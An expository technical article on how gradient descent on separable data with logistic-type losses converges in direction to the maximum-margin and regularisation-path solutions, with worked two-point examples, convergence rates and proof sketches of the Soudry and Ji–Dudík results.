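# Gradient descent and regularised solutions: what the general-loss results for separable data show

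## Linear classifiers whose training loss has no minimum

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training method to arrive at one solution among many without an explicit penalty that favours it. It matters because large models usually have many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, and some of these do much better on new data than others. The simplest place to study it is binary classification with a linear rule, on data that such a rule can classify without error. In that setting, no finite weights minimise the logistic regression loss. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, keeps lowering the loss while the weights grow without limit, so it is not obvious which solution it approaches. A natural comparison is explicit regularisation, the older practice of capping or penalising the size of the weights.

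### Classifier, loss and gradient descent

A training set consists of n examples (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a list of d numbers and y_i is a label, +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, also d numbers long, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The signed score of an example is z = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

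A loss ℓ(z) turns the signed score into a penalty. The two standard choices here are the exponential loss e^(−z) and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)). Both are convex and fall strictly towards 0 as z grows, so even a correct prediction costs something, and a higher score always costs less. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training set:

R(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i⟨w, x_i⟩)

Gradient descent starts from some w_0 and repeats the update

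w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇R(w_t)

with a constant step size η. The gradient ∇R(w) is the average of the vectors ℓ′(z_i) y_i x_i, where z_i is the signed score of example i, and ℓ′ is negative. Each update therefore adds a positive amount of every y_i x_i to the weights, and the amounts are largest for the examples with the lowest scores.

The step size η must be small enough to avoid overshooting, and the smoothness of the loss determines a safe limit. A loss is β-smooth if its derivative changes by at most β times the change in z. If no x_i is longer than 1, the risk is also β-smooth, and any η up to 1/β guarantees that each update lowers the risk by at least (η/2)‖∇R(w_t)‖². For the logistic loss, β is 1/4, so η can be as large as 4. The exponential loss is not smooth, because its slope steepens without bound for badly misclassified examples. The same guarantee still holds when η is at most 1/R(w_0),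 because the risk never rises above its starting value.

### Separable data and the margin

Data are linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive signed score. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, recall that n linearly independent examples are always separable, because the equations ⟨w, x_i⟩ = y_i then have a solution, which gives every example a signed score of exactly 1. Training data are therefore often separable when a model has more parameters than training examples, whether or not the labels are noisy.

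Let the training data be two examples in the plane, x_1 = (0.5, 0) with label +1 and x_2 = (0, −1) with label −1. For w = (a, b) the signed scores are 0.5a and b, so every w with two positive entries separates the data.

We can rank the linear classifiers that separate the data by their margin, which is the smallest signed score over the training set when w is scaled to length 1. This is the distance from the decision boundary (the line ⟨w, x⟩ = 0) to the nearest example.

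| Unit vector | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| (0.89, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The maximum-margin direction is û = (2, 1)/√5, where the two scores are equal and turning the vector either way lowers one of them. Its margin γ̂ is 1/√5, about 0.447. A separable data set always has exactly one such direction. If two different unit vectors shared the largest margin, their average would score at least that margin on every example and have length less than 1, so rescaling it to length 1 would give a larger margin.

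All these boundaries pass through the origin. A modeller who wants an offset can append a constant 1 to every x, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weight on the constant then counts towards the length of w. The textbook support vector machine leaves the offset out of the length, so its solution is not quite the maximum-margin direction in the enlarged space.

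### Why the weights never stop growing

Let the only training point be x = 1 with label +1, so that the weight w is a single number, and use the exponential loss. The risk is e^(−w), whose infimum of 0 is not reached at any finite w. Gradient descent from w = 0 with step size η = 1/2 adds ½e^(−w) at each step, so w moves through 0.5, 0.80, 1.03 and 1.21. It is about 6.2 after a thousand steps and about 13.1 after a million, and it grows without bound, like the logarithm of the number of steps.

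Soudry and colleagues give a short argument that the risk has no minimum when the data are separable. Let v be any vector that separates the data. The inner product of v with ∇R(w) is the average of the terms ℓ′(z_i) · y_i⟨v, x_i⟩. In each term, ℓ′(z_i) is negative and y_i⟨v, x_i⟩ is positive, so the average is negative and the gradient is nonzero at every finite w. A minimum would need a zero gradient. Multiplying v by an ever larger constant sends every score to infinity and the risk to 0.

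Gradient descent must therefore leave every bounded region. Among weight vectors of length at most B, the risk has a minimum above 0. Gradient descent with a suitable step drives the risk to its infimum, 0, so the risk eventually falls below that minimum and stays there, and from then on ‖w_t‖ exceeds B.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) gives explicit bounds on the risk and the length of w for the exponential loss. It analyses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to 0, with continuous time t in place of the step count. If the risk starts at 1 and no example is longer than 1, the risk at time t lies between 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + γ̂²t), and the length of w is at least ln(1 + γ̂²t). In the one-number example, γ̂ is 1, so the two bounds on the risk coincide, and w is exactly ln(1 + t). For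 the pair of points in the plane, γ̂² is 0.2, so the risk at time 1,000 is between about 0.001 and 0.005.

The training loss does have a minimum if, for example, the point x = 1 is labelled +1 twice and −1 once. The risk is then (2e^(−w) + e^w)/3, which is smallest at w = ½ ln 2, about 0.35, and gradient descent converges there. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) contrasts separable data with non-separable data, for which the logistic loss has a unique, finite minimiser. Least squares also has minimisers, unlike the logistic loss on separable data. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, explains that a linear regression with more parameters than examples can have infinitely many exact minimisers, and that gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm.

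The direction w_t/‖w_t‖ can still converge. Only the direction affects classification, because w and 100w give scores of the same sign on every input. The length matters when the score is read as a confidence. Under the logistic model, the probability of a label is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With w = (2, 1), both points in the plane have a score of 1, so their labels have a probability of 73%. With w = (20, 10), the predictions are the same but the probability is above 99.99%.

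### The regularisation path

An explicit cap on the length makes the problem well behaved. For each B, let

w̄(B) = the vector that minimises R(w) among all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B.

The regularisation path is the curve these solutions trace as B grows. When the risk has no minimiser, each w̄(B) is unique. Any vector that minimises the risk over the ball must then have length exactly B. If two different vectors of length B both did so, convexity would imply that every point between them did too, but those points lie strictly inside the ball, where the length is less than B.

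In the two-point example with the exponential loss, each point w = (a, b) on the path has the lowest loss on its circle. The negative gradient there points straight outwards, so a/b = ½e^(b − a/2). Taking logs gives b − a/2 = ln(2a/b). If a/b were 2 or more, the left side would be zero or negative and the right side positive, so a/b must be less than 2. The gap b − a/2 between the two scores therefore stays below ln 4, and a/b approaches 2 as both weights grow.

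| Length cap B | w̄(B) | Direction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.31 |
| 10 | (8.44, 5.37) | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.42 |
| 100 | (88.9, 45.8) | (0.889, 0.458) | 0.444 |

The direction tends to û = (0.894, 0.447), although nobody put the margin into the objective.

Practitioners more often use a penalty than a cap on the norm. The penalised solution u_λ minimises R(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖², and it exists and is unique for every λ > 0 even though R alone has no minimiser. The penalised and capped solutions trace the same curve. If some vector with norm at most ‖u_λ‖ had a lower risk than u_λ, it would also have a lower penalised objective, so u_λ equals w̄(B) for B = ‖u_λ‖. Shrinking λ to 0 corresponds to letting B grow to infinity.

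The data, the loss and a measure of length alone define w̄(B), so any solver that works correctly returns the same solution. The direction that training follows can depend on the training method, even with the same data and loss. Soudry and colleagues warned that switching from gradient descent to Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately, changes the bias. Later work qualifies that warning. According to the survey in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam with a fixed positive stability constant (a small number in the denominator of the rescaling) still goes to the ordinary maximum-margin direction. Without that constant, it maximises a different margin, which measures the size of w by its largest entry.

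### Three claims in one phrase

"Gradient descent converges to a regularised solution" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

As t and B go to infinity, the gradient descent direction w_t/‖w_t‖ and the regularised solution's direction w̄(B)/B approach the same unit vector ū. This result does not compare the lengths of w_t and w̄(B), and it covers only the limit of unlimited training and vanishing regularisation.

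For gradient descent and the regularised solution to reach the same point at matched norm or time, the distance between w_t and its partner on the regularisation path has to be small. Converging in direction does not ensure this. The vectors (100, 0) and (100, 10) are 10 apart at an angle of 5.7°, while (10,000, 0) and (10,000, 100) are 100 apart at an angle of 0.57°. The distance also depends on the pairing. In the one-number example, pairing by time with λ = 1/(ηt) puts gradient descent at 4.6 and the penalised solution at 3.4 when ηt is 100, and at 13.8 and 11.4 when ηt is a million, so the gap widens. Pairing by length removes the gap, because two positive numbers of the same length are equal. With more than one weight, there may be no pairing that works. Wu and colleagues found that the distance can shrink to zero or diverge, depending on the data.

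If the gradient descent and regularisation paths share a limit direction, they make the same predictions in the limit, except possibly for inputs exactly on the boundary, and so have the same error rate on new data. That error rate may still be high. The two paths can also differ on measures that depend on the length of the weight vector, such as logistic loss. Wu and colleagues proved that when the labels come from a noisy logistic model, the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity along any sequence of weights that converges in direction and grows without bound. Gradient descent that stops early can do far better than its limit, and so can a regularised solution with a moderate λ.

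### The 2020 theorem

The claim about directions is the one that Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, settled. Suppose the loss is convex, differentiable and strictly decreasing to 0, no weight vector attains the infimum of the risk, and the step size is small enough. Then

lim w_t/‖w_t‖ (as t → ∞) = lim w̄(B)/B (as B → ∞), whenever either limit exists.

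For separable data, the step size η is "small enough" if each update lowers the risk by at least (η/2)‖∇R(w_t)‖² and η is at most 1/(2R(w_0)). Earlier proofs covered losses with an exponential tail, which shrink like e^(−z) for large z, but Ji and colleagues needed no assumption about the tail.

This statement relies on the loss having no minimum. When a convex function does have minimisers, gradient descent and the regularised solutions can end at different points. In *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar give an example of a function of two variables with a whole line of minimisers. The regularised solutions end at the point on that line nearest the start, while gradient descent drifts sideways as it descends and ends at another. When the weights instead go to infinity, dividing by their length makes any fixed offset between the two paths vanish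 in the limit. An offset that grew in proportion to the length would remain, so the main task of the proof is to rule that out.

The theorem is useful in practice for finding the limiting direction of gradient descent from the regularised solutions. The limit of w̄(B)/B comes from a family of static minimisation problems, which involve no step size or starting point, and gradient descent converges to the same direction. The theorem alone does not determine this direction, which depends on the loss. For exponential tails it is û, but other losses can lead to a direction with a much smaller margin.

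The theorem also requires at least one of the two limits to exist, in which case both do, but for some losses neither exists. Ji and colleagues built a smooth, convex, strictly decreasing loss that alternates forever between stretches of e^(−z) and stretches of 1/z, with the switching points chosen so that w̄(B)/B keeps oscillating on some data set. By the theorem, the direction of gradient descent on that data set has no limit either.

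## Logistic and exponential losses: the direct analysis and where it stops

The first results of this kind concerned boosting, which builds a classifier by adding one simple rule at a time. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss, changing a single weight each round. Schapire and colleagues linked it to large ℓ1 margins in 1998, and later work proved that with small enough steps it reaches the largest ℓ1 margin. The ℓ1 margin is the smallest signed score when the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie showed in 2004 that the penalised solutions for logistic-type losses tend to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes. Soudry and colleagues, who recount this history, knew of no earlier study of plain gradient descent without a penalty.

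Their answer is a formula for the whole late stage of training. On separable data, with a loss that has an exponential tail,

w_t = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1, and the residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin direction û stretched until its lowest score is 1, so its length is 1/γ̂. For the two points in the plane from the previous section, ŵ = (2, 1). Since ln t grows and ρ(t) does not, the direction of w_t tends to û.

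### Which examples drive the updates

To shorten the formulas, replace every x_i by y_i x_i, so that all labels become +1 and the signed score is ⟨w, x_i⟩. Take the exponential loss, and suppose for the moment that the direction of w_t has a limit u that separates the data. Then w_t = g(t)u + ρ(t), where g(t) goes to infinity and ρ(t) is small compared with g(t). The negative gradient is

−∇R(w_t) = (1/n) Σ e^(−g(t)⟨u, x_i⟩) e^(−⟨ρ(t), x_i⟩) x_i

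The first exponential determines which examples matter. If u gives one example a score of 0.4 and another 0.5, then, ignoring ρ, the first has e^1 ≈ 2.7 times the influence of the second when g is 10, and e^10 ≈ 22,000 times when g is 100. Eventually only the examples with the smallest score under u contribute, and each update is a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients. Because the length of w_t goes to infinity, the starting point and the early updates become negligible, so u must also be such a combination.

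Now rescale u so that its lowest score is 1, and call the result ŵ. It satisfies

ŵ = Σ α_i x_i, with α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 whenever ⟨ŵ, x_i⟩ > 1

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for a constrained problem, for the hard-margin support vector machine, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to every score being at least 1. They are sufficient because, if v is any other vector with all scores at least 1, then ⟨v, ŵ⟩ = Σ α_i⟨v, x_i⟩ ≥ Σ α_i = ‖ŵ‖², so v cannot be shorter than ŵ. The examples with positive α_i are the support vectors. In the two-point example, (2, 1) = 4·(0.5, 0) + 1·(0, 1), so both points are support vectors.

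So far the argument has assumed that a limit direction exists, and it gives no clue to how fast the weights grow.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Soudry and colleagues removed the assumption by substituting the formula into the dynamics. The short version of their proof uses gradient flow and the exponential loss. Try w(t) = ŵ ln t + w̃ with a constant vector w̃. The left side of the flow equation, the speed of w, is ŵ/t. On the right side, an example with score 1 under ŵ contributes (1/n) · (1/t) · e^(−⟨w̃, x_i⟩) x_i, because e^(−ln t) is 1/t. The two sides agree if w̃ solves

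(1/n) e^(−⟨w̃, x_i⟩) = α_i for every lowest-scoring example.

An example whose score under ŵ is θ > 1 contributes a gradient term of order t^(−θ), which shrinks faster than the 1/t terms from the support vectors. The weights must therefore grow logarithmically, because their rate of change is then also of order 1/t and matches the support vectors' contribution.

It remains to show that the true path stays near this guess. Let r(t) = w(t) − ŵ ln t − w̃ be the error, and let q_i = ⟨r, x_i⟩. Differentiating gives

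d/dt ½‖r‖² = (1/t) Σ α_i (e^(−q_i) − 1) q_i + (1/n) Σ t^(−⟨ŵ, x_i⟩) e^(−⟨w̃, x_i⟩) e^(−q_i) q_i

where the first sum runs over the lowest-scoring examples and the second over the rest. The first sum is never positive, since e^(−q) − 1 and q always have opposite signs. In the second, q e^(−q) is at most 1, so the whole sum is at most a constant times t^(−θ), with θ now the second-lowest score under ŵ. As θ exceeds 1, the integral of t^(−θ) up to infinity is finite. The error can therefore grow by only a finite amount in total, and ‖r‖ is bounded. For actual gradient descent and losses that are only approximately exponential, the proof has the same structure but needs bounds on several more terms.

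In the two-point example, gradient flow from zero has the exact solution w(t) = (2 ln(1 + t/8), ln(1 + t/2)). This is (2, 1) ln t plus a residual that converges to (−2 ln 8, −ln 2), about (−4.16, −0.69). The equation for w̃ gives the same limit.

### What the theorem assumes

The loss must be positive, smooth and strictly decreasing to 0, its slope must not vanish for badly misclassified examples, and its derivative must have a tight exponential tail. That last condition means that, for large u and some positive constants μ₊ and μ₋,

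(1 − e^(−μ₋u)) e^(−u) ≤ −ℓ′(u) ≤ (1 + e^(−μ₊u)) e^(−u)

up to constant factors that rescaling the data and the step can absorb. The logistic loss qualifies, because its −ℓ′(u) is e^(−u)/(1 + e^(−u)). The exponential loss has that tail too, and the theorem covers it under the step limit that the initial risk sets. Soudry and colleagues did not need convexity. Nor does the shape of the loss away from the tail have any effect on the limit: the logistic and exponential losses treat misclassified examples very differently, and gradient descent reaches û with both.

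If every example has norm at most 1, the direct analysis covers any constant step size η below 2/β. Larger steps need a different analysis. Within that range, neither the step size nor the starting point affects the limit direction. In least squares with more parameters than examples, by contrast, the solution depends on the starting point.

"Almost every data set" excludes the case in which some example has the lowest score but a coefficient α_i of zero. The equation for w̃ then has no finite solution, since an exponential is never zero. Suppose the flipped examples are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The shortest vector that scores at least 1 on both is ŵ = (1, 0), which is just the first example, so the second has a score of 1 and a coefficient of 0. The second example's contribution to the gradient does not shrink fast enough for the second weight to converge, and that weight grows like ln ln t. At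 a million steps ln ln t is 2.6 and ln t is 13.8, so the weights still point well away from ŵ. This case has probability 0 when the data are drawn from a continuous distribution. The first version of the theorem left it out. The journal version covers every separable data set, with a residual that can grow like ln ln t, so the direction always converges to û.

Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same expansion holds for almost all data sets under stochastic gradient descent with small batches and a small fixed step.

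### A million steps

The expansion gives the convergence rates. The risk falls like 1/t, because each support vector contributes a term of order e^(−ln t). The distance between w_t/‖w_t‖ and û falls only like 1/ln t, because the residual is bounded while ‖w_t‖ grows in proportion to ln t. For the exceptional data sets, the bound on this distance is ln ln t / ln t. The gap between the current margin and γ̂ also closes like 1/ln t.

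The figures below are for the two points in the plane, with the exponential loss, a step size of 1 and a start at zero.

| Steps | w_t | Risk | Angle to û | Margin (maximum 0.447) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | (9.7, 6.2) | 5 × 10^(−3) | 6.2° | 0.421 |
| 10^6 | (23.5, 13.1) | 5 × 10^(−6) | 2.6° | 0.436 |
| 10^9 | (37.3, 20.0) | 5 × 10^(−9) | 1.7° | 0.440 |
| 10^12 | (51.1, 26.9) | 5 × 10^(−12) | 1.2° | 0.442 |

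After a million steps the risk is close to zero, but the classifier's direction is still 2.6° from its limit. Squaring the number of steps, to 10^12, roughly halves the angle.

Soudry and colleagues used an even simpler case to show that the direction rate cannot improve in general. The only example is (1, 0), and the flow starts at (0, 1). The second weight never changes, so w(t) = (ln(1 + t), 1). The angle to û = (1, 0) is 4.1° at t = 10^6 and does not fall below 1° until t is nearly 10^25, when the loss is about 10^(−25). The constants depend on the data. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2018) derived guarantees for reaching approximately maximum-margin solutions that depend on how separable the data are.

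Because convergence is slow, the decision boundary may still be improving when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, which is when people often stop training. If û misclassifies a held-out example, that example's logistic loss grows in proportion to ln t. Soudry and colleagues therefore advised watching the classification error rather than the loss.

They illustrated this by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This matches the predicted pattern, but the theorem does not cover such a network, which was also trained with momentum. Most of the drop in validation error, to 9.1%, had happened by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified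 a few training images. The run is therefore weak evidence that the slow increase in the margin after the training error reaches zero improves accuracy much.

### Tails other than the exponential

The exponential tail entered the argument at two points. It made the lowest-scoring examples dominate, and it made the growth rate a logarithm. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, asked how much of the result survives with other tails, and whether some other tail would get to û faster. They wrote the slope of the loss as −ℓ′(u) = exp(−f(u)), so that f(u) = u for the exponential loss, and imposed these conditions:

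- The loss is analytic (it has a convergent power series around every point), strictly decreasing to 0 and convex for large u.
- The tail is super-polynomial: for every power M, −ℓ′(u) is eventually below u^(−M). Equivalently, f(u) grows faster than ln u.
- The tail does not oscillate: u f′(u) has a limit, possibly infinite, as u grows. A function like f(u) = u + sin u fails this test.

Together they force u f′(u) to infinity, as the domination argument requires. Suppose two examples have scores a₁g and a₂g, where a₁ is larger than a₂. The ratio of the lower-scoring example's influence to the other's is exp(f(a₁g) − f(a₂g)). Because u f′(u) eventually exceeds any constant M, the exponent eventually exceeds M ln(a₁/a₂), so the ratio goes to infinity with g. With a polynomial tail, the ratio stays at a fixed power of a₁/a₂ as g grows, so the higher-scoring examples continue to influence the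 solution and the limit can differ from û.

This gives a weaker theorem than the one for exponential tails. Nacson and colleagues assumed that the direction of w_t converges to a separating direction and that the direction of the gradient also converges. Under these assumptions, they proved that the limit of w_t's direction is û for almost all data sets. They could drop the two assumptions only when −ℓ′(u) is exp(−u^ν) with ν above 1/4. In other cases, the theorem doesn't prove that the limit exists.

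Among the super-polynomial tails in the family studied, and with a fixed step, the best possible order for the margin gap is 1/ln t, which the exponential tails of commonly used losses achieve. For tails lighter than exponential, the upper bound on the gap is 1/f^(−1)(ln t), or 1/√(ln t) when f(u) = u². Some data sets attain this bound and others do better. For heavier tails, the gap is at least of order 1/ln t. When ν is between 1/4 and 1, the order is the same as for exponential tails, but the constants are worse. The comparison excludes tails that decay extremely fast and still assumes that the directions converge.

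Nacson and colleagues called this result somewhat surprising and had no intuitive explanation for it. The informal expansion in their appendix suggests one. For a general tail they look for a solution of the form

w(t) ≈ g(t)ŵ + h(t)a + b

in which a is a fixed vector that sets the balance among the support vectors and b is orthogonal to all of them. Matching terms requires g′ = exp(−f(g)) and h = 1/f′(g). There are then two sources of error in the direction, one of size h/g and one of size 1/g. The table gives their leading-order sizes after a million steps, with ŵ, a and b all treated as vectors of length 1.

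| −ℓ′(u) | Growth of the weights, g | Error from the balance, h/g | Error from b, 1/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−√u) | (ln t)² ≈ 191 | 0.145 | 0.005 |
| e^(−u) | ln t ≈ 13.8 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| e^(−u²) | √(ln t) ≈ 3.7 | 0.036 | 0.269 |

With a heavy tail the weights grow quickly, so b soon becomes negligible relative to them, but the imbalance among the support vectors grows almost as fast as the weights. With a light tail the imbalance shrinks, but the weights barely grow, so b still matters. The exponential tail makes the errors from b and from the imbalance equal, which minimises the larger of the two. Another tail can still do better on a particular data set, such as one with a single training example, where there is no imbalance and e^(−√u) converges to û much faster than e^(−u).

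### Steps that grow as the gradient shrinks

The logarithm is slow because the gradient fades along with the risk. For the exponential loss, a second argument makes it clear how much this costs, and it involves no expansion around ŵ. Nacson and colleagues took it from earlier work by Gunasekar and colleagues and added the rates. Take the inner product of −∇R(w) with û. Every example scores at least γ̂ under û, so the result is at least γ̂ times the average of the e^(−z_i), and that average is R(w) itself. If no example is longer than 1, this gives

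γ̂ R(w) ≤ ‖∇R(w)‖ ≤ R(w)

A step of size η moves w a distance η‖∇R‖ and lowers ln R by about η‖∇R‖²/R, which is at least γ̂η‖∇R‖. So −ln R rises by at least γ̂ per unit of distance travelled, apart from a correction whose total is finite. The lowest score is at least −ln R − ln n, and ‖w‖ grows by at most the distance travelled, so the margin is at least γ̂ minus a constant divided by that distance. With a fixed step the distance grows like ln t, which gives the 1/ln t rate again.

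The remedy is to travel further. Nacson and colleagues divided each update by the current risk:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇R(w_t)/R(w_t), with η_t = 1/√(t + 1)

The rescaled gradient always has length between γ̂ and 1, so after t steps the weights have moved a distance of order √t. The correction for finite steps adds up to about ln t, and the margin gap is of order ln t/√t. The best methods for solving the hard-margin problem directly reach a gap of about 1/√t after t passes over the data, so the rescaled method is nearly as good. The proof covers only the exponential loss.

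In the two-point example, a million such steps from zero bring w to about (799, 401). The angle between w and û is 0.08°, and the margin is within 0.1% of its maximum. Gradient descent with a step of 1 would need more than 10^174 steps to get that far.

Nacson and colleagues also tested neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, using a version of gradient descent that divides the gradient by its length. On MNIST handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer reached a test error of 1.4%, compared with 1.91% for ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network reached 6.93%, compared with 9.90%. The standard recipe of small batches, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on the length of the weights) did better on CIFAR-10, at 4.45%.

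They also remarked that, with normalised steps from zero, the loss of w_t comes within ε of the loss on the regularisation path, the lowest at the same length, after about ln(n/ε)/γ̂² steps. This doesn't show that the directions are close, because both losses tend to 0 anyway and two long vectors can have nearly equal losses while pointing in visibly different directions.

### Why the method needs the answer first

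The direct analysis has to start from a guess at the direction ŵ, the coefficients α_i and the growth rate ln t, because the error r(t) in the proof is the difference between the iterate and ŵ ln t + w̃. For an exponential tail, the argument about the lowest-scoring examples supplies all three. With other super-polynomial tails the direction is still û, but the growth rate is harder to find. Nacson and colleagues describe the equation for it, g′ = exp(−f(g)), as "generally intractable", and they give a closed-form approximation only when ln f′ is small compared with f. With a polynomial tail every example continues to affect the direction, so there is no small set of support vectors from which to build ŵ. For the alternating loss that Ji and colleagues constructed, there is a data set on which gradient descent does not converge to any fixed direction.

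The second argument avoids the expansion, but it relies on the exponential loss satisfying −ℓ′ = ℓ. It also measures progress against û, which is the wrong target when the limit is not û.

A proof for a general convex loss therefore needs to compare gradient descent with something that exists whatever the loss's tail looks like. The regularised solutions w̄(B) exist for every B, but they change with B, and we cannot assume in advance that their directions converge as B grows.

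## If gradient descent settles on a direction, regularised solutions settle on it too

Ji and colleagues proved the equivalence in two halves. The half in this section assumes that the direction of gradient descent converges and concludes that the regularised solutions converge to the same direction. It uses nothing specific to classification. Let f be any differentiable convex function that is never negative and does not reach its infimum, and let w̄(B) now be the vector that minimises f among all vectors of length at most B. Run gradient descent on f with a small enough constant step η. Then:

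if w_t/‖w_t‖ → ū as t → ∞, then w̄(B)/B → ū as B → ∞.

The lower bound of 0 is only a convention, because adding a constant to f changes neither its gradient nor w̄(B).

For example, f(a, b) = e^(−a) + (b − 3)² has no training data and no margin. It approaches its infimum, 0, as a grows with b held at 3. Gradient descent brings b to 3 while a grows like ln t, so its direction tends to (1, 0). By the theorem, the regularised solutions also converge in direction to (1, 0).

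### The distance inequality

The proof rests on one inequality, which holds at every step and for every vector w:

‖w_{t+1} − w‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w‖² + 2η(f(w) − f(w_{t+1}))

Three lines give it:

1. ‖w_{t+1} − w‖² = ‖w_t − w‖² + 2η⟨∇f(w_t), w − w_t⟩ + η²‖∇f(w_t)‖²
2. ⟨∇f(w_t), w − w_t⟩ ≤ f(w) − f(w_t)
3. η²‖∇f(w_t)‖² ≤ 2η(f(w_t) − f(w_{t+1}))

Line 1 substitutes the update w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇f(w_t) and expands the square. Line 2 follows from convexity, because the graph of f lies on or above its tangent at w_t. Line 3 restates the condition that each step lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f(w_t)‖². Substituting lines 2 and 3 into line 1 cancels the two f(w_t) terms.

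If f(w) is no larger than f(w_{t+1}), the step from w_t to w_{t+1} cannot increase the distance to w. If f(w) is smaller by at least ε, the step reduces the squared distance by at least 2ηε. Suppose gradient descent starts at a distance of 10 from w, with η = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The squared distance starts at 100 and each such step reduces it by at least 0.01, so there can be at most 10,000 of these steps. The same argument works for any w and any ε > 0, so f(w_t) falls to the infimum of f. Since no vector attains the infimum, the length of w_t goes to infinity.

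Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that this is close to the textbook convergence proof for gradient descent, in which w is a minimiser. When f has minimisers, the distance from gradient descent to each of them never increases, and it converges to one of them.

When f has no minimiser, no fixed w can serve as the reference vector for the whole run. Eventually f(w_t) drops below f(w), and the inequality then allows the distance to w to grow. Ji and colleagues therefore used w̄(B) instead and let B grow.

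### Inside the ball of radius B

No vector of length at most B has a lower value of f than w̄(B). As long as the new iterate w_{t+1} is in the ball of radius B, then,

‖w_{t+1} − w̄(B)‖ ≤ ‖w_t − w̄(B)‖.

It doesn't matter whether earlier iterates were also in the ball, because f falls at every step and so was at least as high at those iterates as at the latest one.

The two points in the plane from the earlier sections are an example. For them, w̄(10) is (8.44, 5.37), and gradient flow from zero has an exact solution. Gradient flow needs no step-size condition because convexity alone gives the continuous version of the inequality.

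| Time t | w(t) | Length of w(t) | Distance to w̄(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | (1.62, 1.79) | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | (5.21, 3.93) | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 506 | (8.33, 5.54) | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | (9.67, 6.22) | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The distance falls until the flow reaches the surface of the ball, where it passes within about 0.2 of w̄(10). The flow then moves away from w̄(10) towards regularised solutions with larger B.

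### Why the two directions cannot differ

Suppose the regularised solutions do not converge to ū. Then there is some fixed angle such that, for arbitrarily large values of B, w̄(B) is at least that angle away from ū. Say the angle is 30° and one such B is 100.

As r increases from 0 to 100, the distance from rū to w̄(100) falls from 100 at r = 0 to 62 at r = 50, and reaches its minimum of 50 at r = 100 cos 30° = 86.6. It then rises to 50.7 at r = 95 and 51.8 at r = 100.

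Gradient descent follows this ray more and more closely, so one iterate lands near 86.6ū and a later one near 100ū, both in the ball. The later iterate is about 1.8 farther from w̄(100) than the earlier one, which contradicts the inequality.

The same argument works for any nonzero angle, not only 30°. The point on the ray nearest to w̄(B) lies strictly inside the ball, so gradient descent would have to pass it and then move away from w̄(B) before leaving the ball. This is a contradiction unless w̄(B) is on the ray.

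The proof has to allow for two errors, because the iterates do not lie exactly on the ray and do not have lengths of exactly 86.6 and 100. If no step is longer than 1, the first iterate longer than 85.6 has a length of at most 86.6, and the first longer than 99 has a length of at most 100, so each length is within 1 of its target. If the direction of an iterate differs from ū by ε, the iterate is at most ε times its length away from the ray.

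At B = 100 the two length errors could add up to 2, which is more than the increase of 1.8. But the increase grows in proportion to B, while the length errors still add up to at most 2. At B = 1,000 the increase is 17.6, so even after subtracting 2 there is a contradiction if ε is below about 0.008, or half a degree. Gradient descent eventually meets that requirement because its direction converges to ū.

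For a general angle θ, the unit vectors w̄(B)/B and ū are a distance δ = 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The point Bū is Bδ from w̄(B), and the nearest point on the ray is Bδ cos(θ/2) from it. The increase is therefore Bδ(1 − cos(θ/2)), which is more than Bδ³/8.

The argument also needs the point on the ray nearest to w̄(B) to be far from the origin, because the early iterates may point anywhere. If w̄(B) were at right angles to ū, the nearest point would be the origin. Ji and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing a late iterate with the starting point. Gradient descent from zero starts at distance B from w̄(B), and it must be no farther away when it nears Bū. The distance from Bū to w̄(B) exceeds B whenever the angle between them exceeds 60°, so for large B the angle can be at most slightly above 60°. The nearest point on the ray is then at least roughly B/2 from the origin, and it moves out to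 infinity as B grows.

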